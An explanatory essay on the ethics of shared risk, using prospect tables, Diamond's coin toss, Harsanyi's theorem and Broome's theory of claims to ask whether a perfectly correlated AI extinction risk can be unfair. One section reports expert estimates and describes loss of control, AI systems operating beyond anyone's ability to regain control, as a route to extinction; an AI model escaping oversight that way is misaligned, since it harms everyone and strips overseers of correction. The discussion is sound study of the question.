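# Fairness when everyone faces the same risk of extinction

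## What it means for everyone to face the same risk

Moral philosophers and welfare economists ask how a society should share out dangers as well as goods. A new road or vaccine programme will help many people and may kill a few, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Adding up the expected deaths helps answer this, but many people think it leaves something out, because two policies with the same expected deaths can distribute the risk very differently. One may spread it across a whole country while another concentrates it in a single village. The villagers can object that the second policy is unfair to them because they face a higher risk than everyone else.

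Much of the theory behind this complaint comes from the economist Peter Diamond and the philosopher John Broome. Diamond used the example of a coin toss to argue that equal chances can matter even when equal results are impossible. Broome traced fairness to the claims that particular people have to a good. Both ideas fit most naturally where some people win and others lose. Extinction is an odd case because an event that would kill every living person gives each of them the same chance of death and leaves nobody better off than anybody else. Running such a risk can therefore seem fair, even if it is wrong for other reasons.

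### Reading a prospect by rows and by columns

Writing risks down in a table helps to test that inference. The philosopher Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, uses a table called a prospect. Each row is a person, and each column is a possible state of the world with a probability attached. The number in each cell is how well that person fares in that state.

Take two people, Ann and Ben, with 1 for living and 0 for dying. There are two equally likely states. Here are three prospects, each with one expected death:

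| Prospect | Person | State 1 (probability ½) | State 2 (probability ½) | Chance of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Ann | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Split | Ben | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Joint | Ann | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Joint | Ben | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Loaded | Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loaded | Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ex ante judgement works along the rows, using the chances each person faces before anyone knows the outcome. Split and Joint then look the same, since Ann and Ben have even odds in both, while Loaded looks very bad for Ann. An ex post judgement works down the columns, first comparing how people fare in each state and then taking into account how likely each state is. Split and Loaded then look alike, because in every state one person dies and the other survives, while in Joint either both die or both survive.

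The Latin terms are a little misleading because, as Bovens points out, an evaluator makes the ex post judgement before the event too. She makes it from the standpoint of the possible outcomes rather than each person's odds. A utilitarian who cares only about average well-being gets ½ for all three prospects from either standpoint, and so has no preference among them. Anyone who does have a preference must be responding to how the prospects distribute lives and chances.

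Joint is the only one of the three that is equal on both readings. It is also a miniature of extinction.

### Independent and perfectly correlated risk

Split and Joint differ in how Ann's fate is correlated with Ben's. In Split, Ben dies if Ann lives, while in Joint he lives if she does. A risk like the one in Joint, which strikes either everyone exposed or no one, is perfectly correlated. Independent risk falls between the two, because one person's fate gives no information about another's. Bovens illustrates the range with raw milk and eggs, where the danger is sometimes a small chance of an outbreak with mass casualties and a good chance of no harm at all, and sometimes a small but steady number of isolated cases.

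The contrast becomes extreme with large numbers. Suppose each of 8 billion people faces a 1% chance of death, and that the risks are, first, independent. The expected death toll is 80 million. The standard deviation (the square root of 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.99) is only about 8,900, so the actual toll will almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million. People can know in advance that roughly 80 million will die and the other 7.92 billion will survive, though not who will die. The chance that all 8 billion survive is 0.99 raised to the power of 8 billion, a decimal with about 35 million zeros after the point.

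If the risk is instead perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected toll is still 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million. But a toll near 80 million, which was almost certain in the previous case, is now impossible, and the standard deviation is close to 800 million.

A person who looked only at her own row could not tell which of these worlds she lived in, because her odds are 99 to 1 in both. The difference is in the columns. The correlated prospect has only two, while the independent one has 2 to the power of 8 billion, one for every possible combination of living and dead. In practically every one of those columns that has any real chance of occurring, some people die and most survive.

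Bovens uses an example to show that perfectly correlated risks do well by the standard of equality. Three people eat an unregulated food that has a one-third probability of killing all three. Regulation would keep everyone healthy but lower each person's well-being from 1 to ⅔, which equals the average without regulation. A policy analyst who wants only to reduce unequal outcomes is indifferent between the two options, as is one who wants only to reduce unequal expectations. To prefer the safe food, an analyst needs some other concern, such as avoiding catastrophes or reducing each individual's risk.

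### Extinction from AI, and how likely people think it is

AI extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes a single event that kills everyone. The table's rows are the people alive when someone takes the risk; they don't include people who would never be born. The route to extinction that researchers discuss most is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. According to the report, some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others consider it implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report gives no agreed probability, and describes the likelihood as uncertain and the potential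 severity as extreme. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established, warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slower risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

Surveys do produce numbers, though mostly for neighbouring events. The most familiar figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Three newer or narrower estimates differ in what they count:

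- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the event is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.
- Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Their threshold is far lower, though: more than a million deaths would meet it, and so would losses of more than $100 billion.
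- On extinction itself, Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament with a figure of roughly 3% for this century.

Individual estimates vary much more. Those collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) run from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, though the people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom". In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replied that such figures have no data behind them and only sound scientific. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years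 from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

Shendruk has a point about precision. There is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency, so the estimates are degrees of belief. Two features of these estimates matter more for fairness than their exact size. The first is that many of them include events with survivors. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves nine tenths alive, and is in that respect closer to Split than to Joint. Permanent disempowerment might be much harder on some people than on others. Only an event that spares nobody is perfectly correlated in the sense the argument requires.

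Forecasters also disagree about how large the risk is, but each gives everyone the same risk. If the event would kill everyone, a forecaster who thinks it has a 99.9% chance of happening must give every person on Earth a 99.9% chance of dying from it, and one who thinks it has a 0.01% chance must give every person 0.01%. Everyone's chances are equal at any level of risk, and the worked example uses 1% only to make the arithmetic easy.

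### Two kinds of complaint

People may object to a risk for different reasons. A comparative complaint is that someone has treated you worse than another person without justification. A non-comparative complaint is about what someone does to you, whatever happens to others.

We can tell the two kinds of complaint apart by imagining that the other person is made worse off. Suppose a factory exposes Ann to a 10% risk of death and Ben to none. Ann can complain that the owners have put all the risk on her. If they then expose Ben to the same 10% risk, that complaint no longer applies, though nobody is safer. If Ann still objects, as she surely will, then she also had a non-comparative complaint about the 10% risk itself.

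The words "without justification" also matter. Bovens contrasts base-jumpers, a few daredevils who take high risks for fun, with ordinary urban cyclists. The jumpers face worse odds, but they chose them, so it is hard to see those odds as unfair to them. Unequal chances are therefore a reason to look for a comparative complaint, but they don't prove that there is one.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a small-scale case of perfectly correlated risk. You are in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström, a mathematician, expects you to refuse, and uses the case to think about AI companies that release ever more capable systems. All four people in the taxi,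 including the driver, have the same odds and will share the same fate, so you can't object that the plan puts you in more danger than the person beside you. You refuse because the plan might kill you and your family for the sake of five minutes.

### The argument that nobody can complain of unfairness

With those terms in place, the tempting inference from the beginning can be set out in steps.

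1. Complaints of unfairness are comparative: a person has one only if someone has treated her worse than somebody else without justification.
2. A perfectly correlated catastrophe gives everyone equal chances and equal outcomes. Before the event each person has the same probability of death, and afterwards either all are alive or all are dead.
3. So nobody has a complaint of unfairness about the risk of such a catastrophe.

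These steps apply to AI, but they would apply equally to an asteroid that someone had steered towards the Earth, or to the taxi.

Step 1 is a claim about what fairness is, and people can reasonably doubt it. If fairness concerns what each person is owed, as it does for Broome, then we can ask whether a person can suffer unfairness when everyone goes without what they are owed. Part of the dispute may be verbal. If someone calls it unfair to gamble with her life and then learns that philosophers use the word only for comparisons between people, she can call the gamble wrong instead and lose nothing important. But part of the dispute may not be verbal, because theories that give fairness its own weight need an account of when it applies.

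Step 2 is plain arithmetic if the table contains only 1s and 0s, but those values are a simplification. Death at 9 and death at 90 both get a 0, although the child loses far more life. People's outcomes also differ in the column where everyone survives. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI development and the wealth it creates are highly concentrated, so the people who would gain most if the gamble succeeded are a small part of those who would die if it failed. People with equal odds of death can therefore have unequal prospects. The deaths in a real AI catastrophe might also not be perfectly correlated, so some people might survive, though this is an objection to applying the argument rather than to its logic.

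People can compare who got to decide as well as their chances and outcomes, so the third step doesn't follow from the first two. In Häggström's story the taxi driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the other eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. Saeri and colleagues found a related mismatch, since their experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks but judged developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them. A prospect table leaves out these differences, so it would be the same whether the whole world had voted for the gamble or one person had taken it alone.

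Finally, step 3 rules out only one kind of complaint. The passenger who tells the driver to wait for the bridge did not make that kind of complaint, and she could accept all three steps without changing her answer.

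## Diamond's objection to Harsanyi and why chances might matter

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that seems to commit almost everyone to being indifferent, as utilitarians are, among Split, Joint and Loaded. Diamond devised his coin-toss example in 1967 as an objection to it. The example's implications for shared risks depend on which of Harsanyi's assumptions it challenges and how strong the replies to it are.

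### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) imagined a society choosing among lotteries over social states, which are full descriptions of how everyone fares. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) discusses a version of his theorem that has three premises.

1. Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory. This means we can give every social state a number, its utility for her, so that she ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers.
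2. Society's preferences obey expected utility theory too.
3. If everybody finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does society, and if somebody also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers it. This is a strong form of ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if every person's own prospect is better under it.

It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

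W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's expected utility, and the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive.

By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility must tie, so society's ranking can depend only on the list of expected utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between lotteries p and q. Each person's expected utility from the toss is halfway between their expected utilities from p and q. By the second premise, society's value for the toss is also halfway between its values for p and q. So moving halfway from one list to another moves society's value halfway, and the same holds for any other fraction. Society's value is therefore linear in people's expected utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them.

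If society treats people alike and their utilities are on a common scale, the weights are equal and only the total matters. We get the same total whether we work along the rows of a prospect table or down its columns. How the prospect distributes chances among people, or correlates their outcomes, cannot affect that total.

Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994), but critics have disputed how much follows from them. The economist Amartya Sen denied that the result amounts to utilitarianism, since its utilities represent preferences among lotteries and may not measure how well off people are. Mongin and Pivato (2016) put more emphasis on another weakness, that the theorem does not carry over well to settings where the probabilities are people's own degrees of belief. Diamond's example avoids both disputes by using a fair coin, whose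 odds everyone knows, and a good that benefits two people equally.

### One kidney and two patients

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally and would benefit equally. Getting the kidney has a utility of 1, and going without has a utility of 0. The official in charge can give the kidney to Ann outright or toss a coin between them.

| Policy | Person | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
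|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gift | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Toss | Ben | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The expected utilities add up to 1 under both policies, so Harsanyi's formula makes them equally good.

We can reach the same result without adding anything up. State dominance is the principle that one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. If the coin lands heads, Ann has the kidney under either policy. If it lands tails, Ann has it under Gift and Ben has it under Toss, and an impartial official thinks those outcomes equally good. Each policy is therefore at least as good as the other by state dominance, so Gift and Toss tie.

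Expected utility theory builds this in through its independence axiom. Under this axiom, if two lotteries are equally good, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions leaves them equally good. "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it" are equally good, so mixing each half and half with "Ann gets it" produces two equally good lotteries. The first is Gift and the second is Toss.

Diamond thought this was plainly wrong. To him, Toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance and Gift gives him none. He objected only to the second premise, that society's preferences should obey the independence axiom. His reason was that a society that obeys the axiom can care about final results but not about how it reached them.

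Other reasons to draw lots are easy to confuse with Diamond's. Epstein and Segal recount the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against partiality and oppression. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, a set of lecture slides, adds that a lottery is simple because it spares an official from ranking a patient of 60 against one of 25 or a baby five days old. To isolate Diamond's reason, we have to suppose that the official is honest, so that there is no corruption to guard against, and finds the choice easy. Many people would still want the official to toss a coin, most likely because Ben would otherwise have no chance.

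### Scoring the toss above the gift

A simple formula that agrees with Diamond adds the square roots of people's expected utilities instead of the expected utilities themselves. Gift then scores √1 + √0 = 1, and Toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2006) studied this formula and one that multiplies people's utilities as ways of dealing with people whose claims are unequal, and judged the sum of square roots the better compromise between efficiency and justice.

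The official has to apply the square root to the expected utilities. If the official instead takes square roots of the final utilities within each state and then averages across states, both policies score 1 again, because in every state one person has 1 and the other has 0. Disliking unequal outcomes is therefore not enough to explain a preference for the coin, and the official has to care about unequal chances.

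Epstein and Segal arrived at a different formula by changing Harsanyi's assumptions. They kept the premises about individuals and Pareto, but dropped society's independence axiom and put two conditions in its place. The first is weaker than independence: if p and q are equally good, it doesn't matter which of them gets the heavier side of a biased coin. The second contradicts independence: society prefers a fair coin between equally good options when people disagree about which is better. Together with a continuity condition, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of expected utilities. A simple case for two people is

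W = A(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂

where A is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With A at 1 the formula would be the square of the total, which ranks options just as a utilitarian does. Lower values penalise differences between people's expected utilities more heavily.

All these formulas give up state dominance, which is a drawback. Suppose tossing the coin takes time and the kidney deteriorates, so the winner gets a benefit of only b instead of 1. However the coin lands, the outcome is now worse than under Gift, since one person gets less and the other still gets nothing. Yet the sum of square roots for the toss is √(2b), which is more than 1 as long as b is greater than ½. An official using that formula would therefore toss the coin to give Ben a chance, even if the delay destroyed nearly half the kidney's benefit.

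| Formula | Gift | Toss | Share of the benefit a toss may waste and still score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.41 | Up to 50% |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | Anything short of 100% |
| Quadratic, A = ½ | 0.5 | 0.75 | Up to about 18% |

These figures don't refute Diamond, because someone who thinks the coin is only slightly better can choose an A close to 1 and waste very little. But anyone who thinks the coin is strictly better, and whose judgements don't change abruptly when the benefit changes slightly, must accept some waste. A utilitarian will ask who benefits from the waste, since in each state nobody gets more than the official could have given a single patient.

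### Whether birth was already a lottery

Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*. According to Segal's summary, part of his reply is that lotteries do not produce equal allocations. After the toss, one patient has the kidney and the other does not, just as under Gift. This is true but only restates the disagreement, since Diamond never claimed that the coin would equalise results.

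Harsanyi also argued that even if lotteries have value, officials don't need to hold them. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Accidents of birth and life history have already given Ann and Ben their circumstances at random, so tossing a coin would only repeat the lottery.

Epstein and Segal agree that natural lotteries can replace artificial ones. Nobody thinks society should use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, although genes affect people's prospects enormously. On their account, the natural lottery has already taken place, and people no longer have equal claims to the best genes. A preference for randomising applies only where society is still indifferent about who gets the good.

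Epstein and Segal also use the example against Harsanyi. Suppose surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost. When a person's organ failed, society could leave that person with it or force someone chosen at random to swap. A utilitarian is indifferent between these policies, since one person ends up with a failed organ either way. Most people would find the forced swap appalling. Epstein and Segal can explain why it is worse, because in their model a second random draw after nature's can reduce social welfare.

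A deeper problem with Harsanyi's reply is that nature's lottery can settle who gets a prize only if some rule connects its result to the prize. Epstein and Segal imagine two people who differ only in eye colour, one of whom must go to war. A standing rule of drafting the green-eyed person might count as a lottery from the standpoint of people who don't yet know their eye colour. The official who hands Ann the kidney follows no such rule, so she didn't win it in a natural lottery. Even when a rule exists, basing it on a trait set at birth isn't enough to make it fair. Otherwise it would be fair to draft only people of one skin colour. Epstein and Segal leave open whether society should still regard the two people as equal candidates once their eye colour is known. Their model is consistent with either answer, so it can be used to defend Diamond against Harsanyi's examples but not to decide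 which natural lotteries to respect.

### Writing the unfairness into the outcome

A response friendlier to Harsanyi keeps his axioms but changes the values in the table. If Ben misses out under Gift, the official has passed him over, whereas under Toss he has lost a fair draw. If unfair treatment is itself a harm, the table should not give both outcomes a value of 0.

If the harm is worth 0.2, Ben's entries under Gift become −0.2 and the total is 0.8 in each state, while under Toss it remains 1. Toss now has the higher total, and state dominance also favors it because its outcome is better whichever way the coin lands. Broome has defended this approach and gives a separate account of why denying someone a chance can be unfair.

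Redescribing the outcomes needs a justification. Without one, an official who likes to favour Ann on Tuesdays could write "chosen on a Tuesday" into the outcomes and satisfy the same axioms. If every preference can be made to satisfy the axioms this way, they no longer rule anything out. We need a reason to think that losing without a chance differs in a way that matters from losing a coin toss, which is what Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about.

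Redescribing the outcomes also creates a technical problem. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society ranks every lottery that can be built from the list of outcomes, including those that give a single outcome with certainty. Once the list contains "Ann gets the kidney after Ben loses a fair toss", society must rank a lottery in which that outcome is certain. But if Ben was certain to lose, the toss was not fair. Someone who redescribes the outcomes must either make sense of such impossible lotteries or leave them out, in which case the original proof no longer applies as it stands.

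Redescription may still be the right way to think about the case, but it doesn't justify the indifference that Diamond attacked, because anyone who uses it to keep the summing formula must accept that Ben's lack of a chance makes things worse.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose the official tosses the coin and Ann wins. The kidney is still available, and both patients would still benefit from it as much as before. If a minute ago it was better to toss than to give Ann the kidney, it seems better to toss again now. The same will be true after every toss, so nobody will ever get the kidney. A decision-maker who makes a plan and then wants to abandon it, though nothing unexpected has happened, is dynamically inconsistent.

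Epstein and Segal answer that the toss has made a relevant difference, because Ben has had the chance that fairness required and the two patients no longer have equal rights to the kidney. They propose that the official should judge any later choice as part of the whole plan. If the plan is to toss again whenever Ann wins, Ann has to win twice, so her chance falls to ¼ and Ben's rises to ¾. The sum of square roots is then √¼ + √¾, or about 1.37, compared with 1.41 for a single toss. An official who looks at the whole plan will therefore stop after one toss. If the plan is to toss again whoever wins, both chances stay at ½ and the extra toss achieves nothing.

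This kind of consistency requires the official to remember the past, which sometimes has odd results. Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 5 + 2 = 7 and the product is 49. If the loser got both units of money instead, each would expect 6.5 and the product would be 42.25.

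Now suppose the coin lands and person 1 gets the health. If society applies its formula afresh, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, but giving all the money to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, so society would break its promise. To keep the plan, it must add 12 times person 1's utility and 2 times person 2's utility to the original product. The 12 is what person 2 would have had if the coin had landed the other way, and the 2 is what person 1 would have had. As a result, the person who won the health now counts for more than the person who lost it.

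Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one thinks past events can affect what should be done now. Someone who thinks a good decision depends only on what can still happen will reject it and find Diamond's preference unstable. In the kidney case, though, it seems natural to say that the toss gave Ann a right to the kidney. According to Segal, Harsanyi warned that nobody has to follow the coin, and an official who would not follow it was never really offering Ben and Ann an even chance. The charge of inconsistency shows that Diamond's supporters must take past events into account, a substantive commitment that people who care about fair procedures probably had already.

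### What Diamond's preference requires

The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson examine which combinations of views about risk and inequality can accommodate Diamond's judgement. They accept ex ante Pareto and compare two numbers. The first is a person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be as good for her as the gamble she faces. The second is the equally distributed equivalent, the amount that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution.

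Suppose the prize is $100 instead of a kidney, and that Ann and Ben have the same attitude to risk. Tossing a coin for it is as good as giving each of them the certainty equivalent, while giving it to Ann outright is as good as giving each of them the equally distributed equivalent. So the toss is better exactly when the certainty equivalent is larger. If Ann and Ben are neutral about risk, a half chance is worth $50 to each. An official who thinks that $100 for one and nothing for the other is only as good as $40 each will then favour the toss. But if they dislike risk, so that a half chance is worth only $40 to each, and the official is neutral about inequality, giving the money to Ann outright is better.

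In other words, society must be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk. This is harder to justify on some theories of risk than on others, and rank-dependent utility theory is one of the harder cases. It lets a person give extra weight to worse possibilities, for example by treating a chance of ½ as if it were ½ × ½ = ¼. Two half chances of a kidney are then worth only ½ together, while giving it to Ann is worth 1. An official who adds up these values will avoid lotteries because they expose people to risk. Only a strong aversion to inequality could reverse this, and Bradley and Stefánsson find no independent reason to expect the official's aversion to be strong enough. The official also can't apply the theory directly to society's choices, because the theory respects state dominance.

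Bradley and Stefánsson's own proposal, chance-sensitive utility, treats chances as goods in themselves, which, like other goods, can be worth more to someone who has little of them. Going from no chance to a half chance may do more for Ben than going from a half chance to certainty does for Ann. If a half chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney, two half chances are worth 1.2 kidneys, more than the one kidney Ann would get for certain, so even an official who only adds up value will toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this assumption is not ad hoc, since it also explains why people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. They add that anyone who wants goods shared equally has a reason to want chances shared equally, even if the value of chances does not diminish.

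The proposal's weak point is the claim that a chance is good for a person whether or not she cares about it. If Ben loses the toss and dies, it is hard to say what he gained from a chance that meant nothing to him. The theory can also recommend unequal chances. If a chance of p is worth √p to Ann and p to Ben, even odds produce a total value of about 1.21, but giving Ann ¼ and Ben ¾ produces 1.25. Ann would then get the smaller chance because she values small chances more than Ben does, which seems an odd way to defend fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that unequal lotteries can be best in principle, though they think an official will usually lack the information to design them.

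### The conflict behind the coin toss

Whichever explanation is right, Diamond's judgement starts from a case in which people want different results. Epstein and Segal make this explicit in their condition about randomising. A fair coin between two options is strictly better than either option if society is indifferent between them and at least one person prefers the first while another prefers the second. In the kidney case, Ann wants one result and Ben wants the other. If everyone ranks the options as society does, the condition has no cases to apply to, so it is satisfied vacuously.

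In a second version of the example, the hospital is expecting two kidneys in a single box. If the box arrives, both patients get one, and if it is lost, neither does. Ann and Ben both want it to arrive, and society prefers this too, since it is better for everybody. There is no tie to break with a coin, and nobody would suggest replacing a reliable courier with one who loses half the boxes so that the patients could have an equal chance.

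The unreliable courier scores 1.41 on the sum of square roots, the same as Diamond's toss, because each patient again has a half chance. But the alternatives here are a reliable delivery, which scores 2, and a lost box, which scores 0. Diamond's toss improves on Gift by moving half of Ann's chance to Ben, whereas Ben gains nothing from the chance Ann loses with the unreliable courier. Chance-sensitive utility can put a higher value on each patient's half chance, but both patients would still prefer certain delivery, and that preference has nothing to do with fairness between them.

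The unreliable courier case has the same structure as the Joint prospect, with kidneys in place of survival. Neither Ann nor Ben ever lives at the other's expense, so they have no conflict over who gets the good.

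## Broome's theory of fairness and what it says when no claim is met

Diamond thought that Ben should have a chance of the kidney, but he gave no general account of when fairness calls for chances. Broome gave one, starting with *Selecting people randomly* (1984), where he asked when fairness requires an official to choose at random among candidates for a scarce good. He developed his answer in "Fairness" (1990). His theory compares how far an official satisfies different people's claims. The comparison doesn't require people to want different results, so we can apply it to a risk like Joint, where Ann and Ben live or die together.

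### Claims and other reasons

Broome counts a reason to give someone a good as a claim only when it creates a duty to that person. For example, a doctor with one dose of a medicine may have two reasons to give it to Ann. The doctor promised it to her last week, and her recovery would help many other people because she runs the village school. The promise gives Ann a claim because it creates a duty to her. Her usefulness does not, because a doctor who ignored it might let the village down but would break no duty to Ann.

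Broome never gave a full account of where claims come from. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome relied on our ordinary understanding and mentioned needs, debts of gratitude and general rights, including a right to life. A need does not always create a claim. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim on most people who own onions, though she might have a claim on a neighbour she has helped.

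Claims also combine differently from other reasons. When only benefits are at stake, a doctor can add them up and choose the larger total. Broome thought that treating claims this way would ignore the fact that they belong to separate people. He imagined a commander who must send one soldier on a mission that will probably kill whoever goes, an example that Hooker (2005) discusses at length in *Fairness*. One soldier has talents that make success more likely, though she is no more likely than the others to survive. Her talents are a reason to send her, but they don't weaken her claim to stay behind, which is as strong as everyone else's. Fairness therefore calls for drawing lots. Broome accepted that if the mission is important enough, the commander may have to be unfair and send her anyway.

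### Shares and chances in proportion

Broome's rule is that an official should satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes this as a formula. If n people have claims of strength s₁ to sₙ to some good, the first person's fair share of it is

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose Ann's claim has strength 2, Ben's has strength 1, and there are 12 bushels of grain. In proportion to their claims, Ann's fair share is 8 bushels and Ben's is 4. Broome did not want "proportion" taken too precisely, but he insisted that a weaker claim should get something if a stronger one does. An official who simply weighed the two claims against each other might instead give Ann all 12 bushels.

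Now suppose the good is a donor heart. Half a heart is useless, so the official holds a weighted lottery that gives Ann a 2/3 chance of the heart and Ben a 1/3 chance, the same fractions as before. The official could roll a die and give Ben the heart on a 5 or a 6.

### Why a lottery is second best

Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to a single kidney. Giving it to Ann equalises neither their chances nor their results, a coin toss equalises only their chances, and throwing the kidney away equalises both. A coin toss is therefore fairer than simply giving the kidney to Ann, which is how Broome explains Diamond's judgement, but less fair than throwing it away.

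Broome treated fairness as one value among several, and he did not recommend letting every patient die to avoid the unfairness of saving only one, because saving a life matters more. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, took the same approach to a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argued that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance, but that you should save the five without tossing it. Fairness can outweigh other values when less is at stake. Piller imagines two siblings who want different outings on a Sunday afternoon and would each rather stay at home than see the other win a coin toss.

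Broome said that a lottery gives each candidate a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim, and commentators disagree about what he meant. On one reading, a chance is a substitute good, so the coin toss gives Ann and Ben half a kidney each in the form of probability. But this isn't really a division, because an official who divides grain has none left to allocate, whereas after dividing the chances she still has a whole kidney to give to one patient.

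Piller argues that Broome can do without the substitute good. Giving people chances is one way of treating them, so an official who tosses a coin treats Ann and Ben equally in that respect, which makes the toss partly fair. But the toss doesn't partly satisfy Ben's claim to the kidney, and if he loses, he receives none of what he had a claim to.

Broome's wording allows both readings, as Piller admits. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, is closer to the first, because he thinks past chances should affect present ones. Suppose Ben had a chance of getting yesterday's kidney but lost the draw, while a third patient, Carl, has never had a chance. That seems a reason to favour Carl today, which is easy to explain if Ben's chance already gave him something. Piller's reading might explain it too, if officials ought to treat people equally over time as well as within a single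 draw.

### When one claim is stronger

Weighted lotteries have attracted the most criticism. Hooker imagines a dose of medicine that could save either your life or my little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, Broome's rule seems to call for a lottery that gives me about a one in a thousand chance of winning, and if I win, you die. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving you the medicine without a lottery.

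Piller replies that Broome's theory does not have to favour this lottery, because there are two kinds of unfairness to compare. Giving the medicine to the stronger claimant takes away the other person's chance. Holding a lottery risks satisfying the weaker claim and leaving the stronger one unmet, which is more unfair the more the claims differ in strength.

Piller offers no formula for the comparison, but a simple one shows how it could favor either option. It scores an unfair outcome by the losing claim's share of the claims' total strength. If Ann's claim has strength 2 and Ben's has strength 1, giving Ann the heart scores 1/3 and giving it to Ben scores 2/3. A lottery that gives Ann a 2/3 chance and Ben a 1/3 chance has an expected score of 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. So the lottery gives Ben a 1/3 chance but adds 1/9 to the expected unfairness of the outcome, which is an increase of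 1/3 per unit of chance.

| Strengths of the two claims | Weaker claimant's chance in the lottery | Outcome score if the stronger claimant gets the good | Expected outcome score of the lottery | Added unfairness per unit of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

An official who will give up as much as 0.5 for each unit of chance will hold the lottery in the first two cases but not in the third. This fits Piller's judgements, since he favours a lottery when the claims are 51 to 49 and thinks it unfair when they are 90 to 10. A drawback is that this limit has to come from outside Broome's theory, so the reply answers Hooker's example partly by leaving more to judgement.

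Lazenby gives chances less importance. In his view, what a lottery adds to fairness is lexically posterior to fairness in outcome, so it counts only when the outcomes are equally fair. A stronger claimant would then get the heart outright, even if the claims were 51 to 49 in strength. Broome argued against this kind of view with the case of two equally hungry people who each have a 50% chance of some food. If one of them becomes very slightly less hungry, it is hard to believe that his fair chance drops from 50% to nothing.

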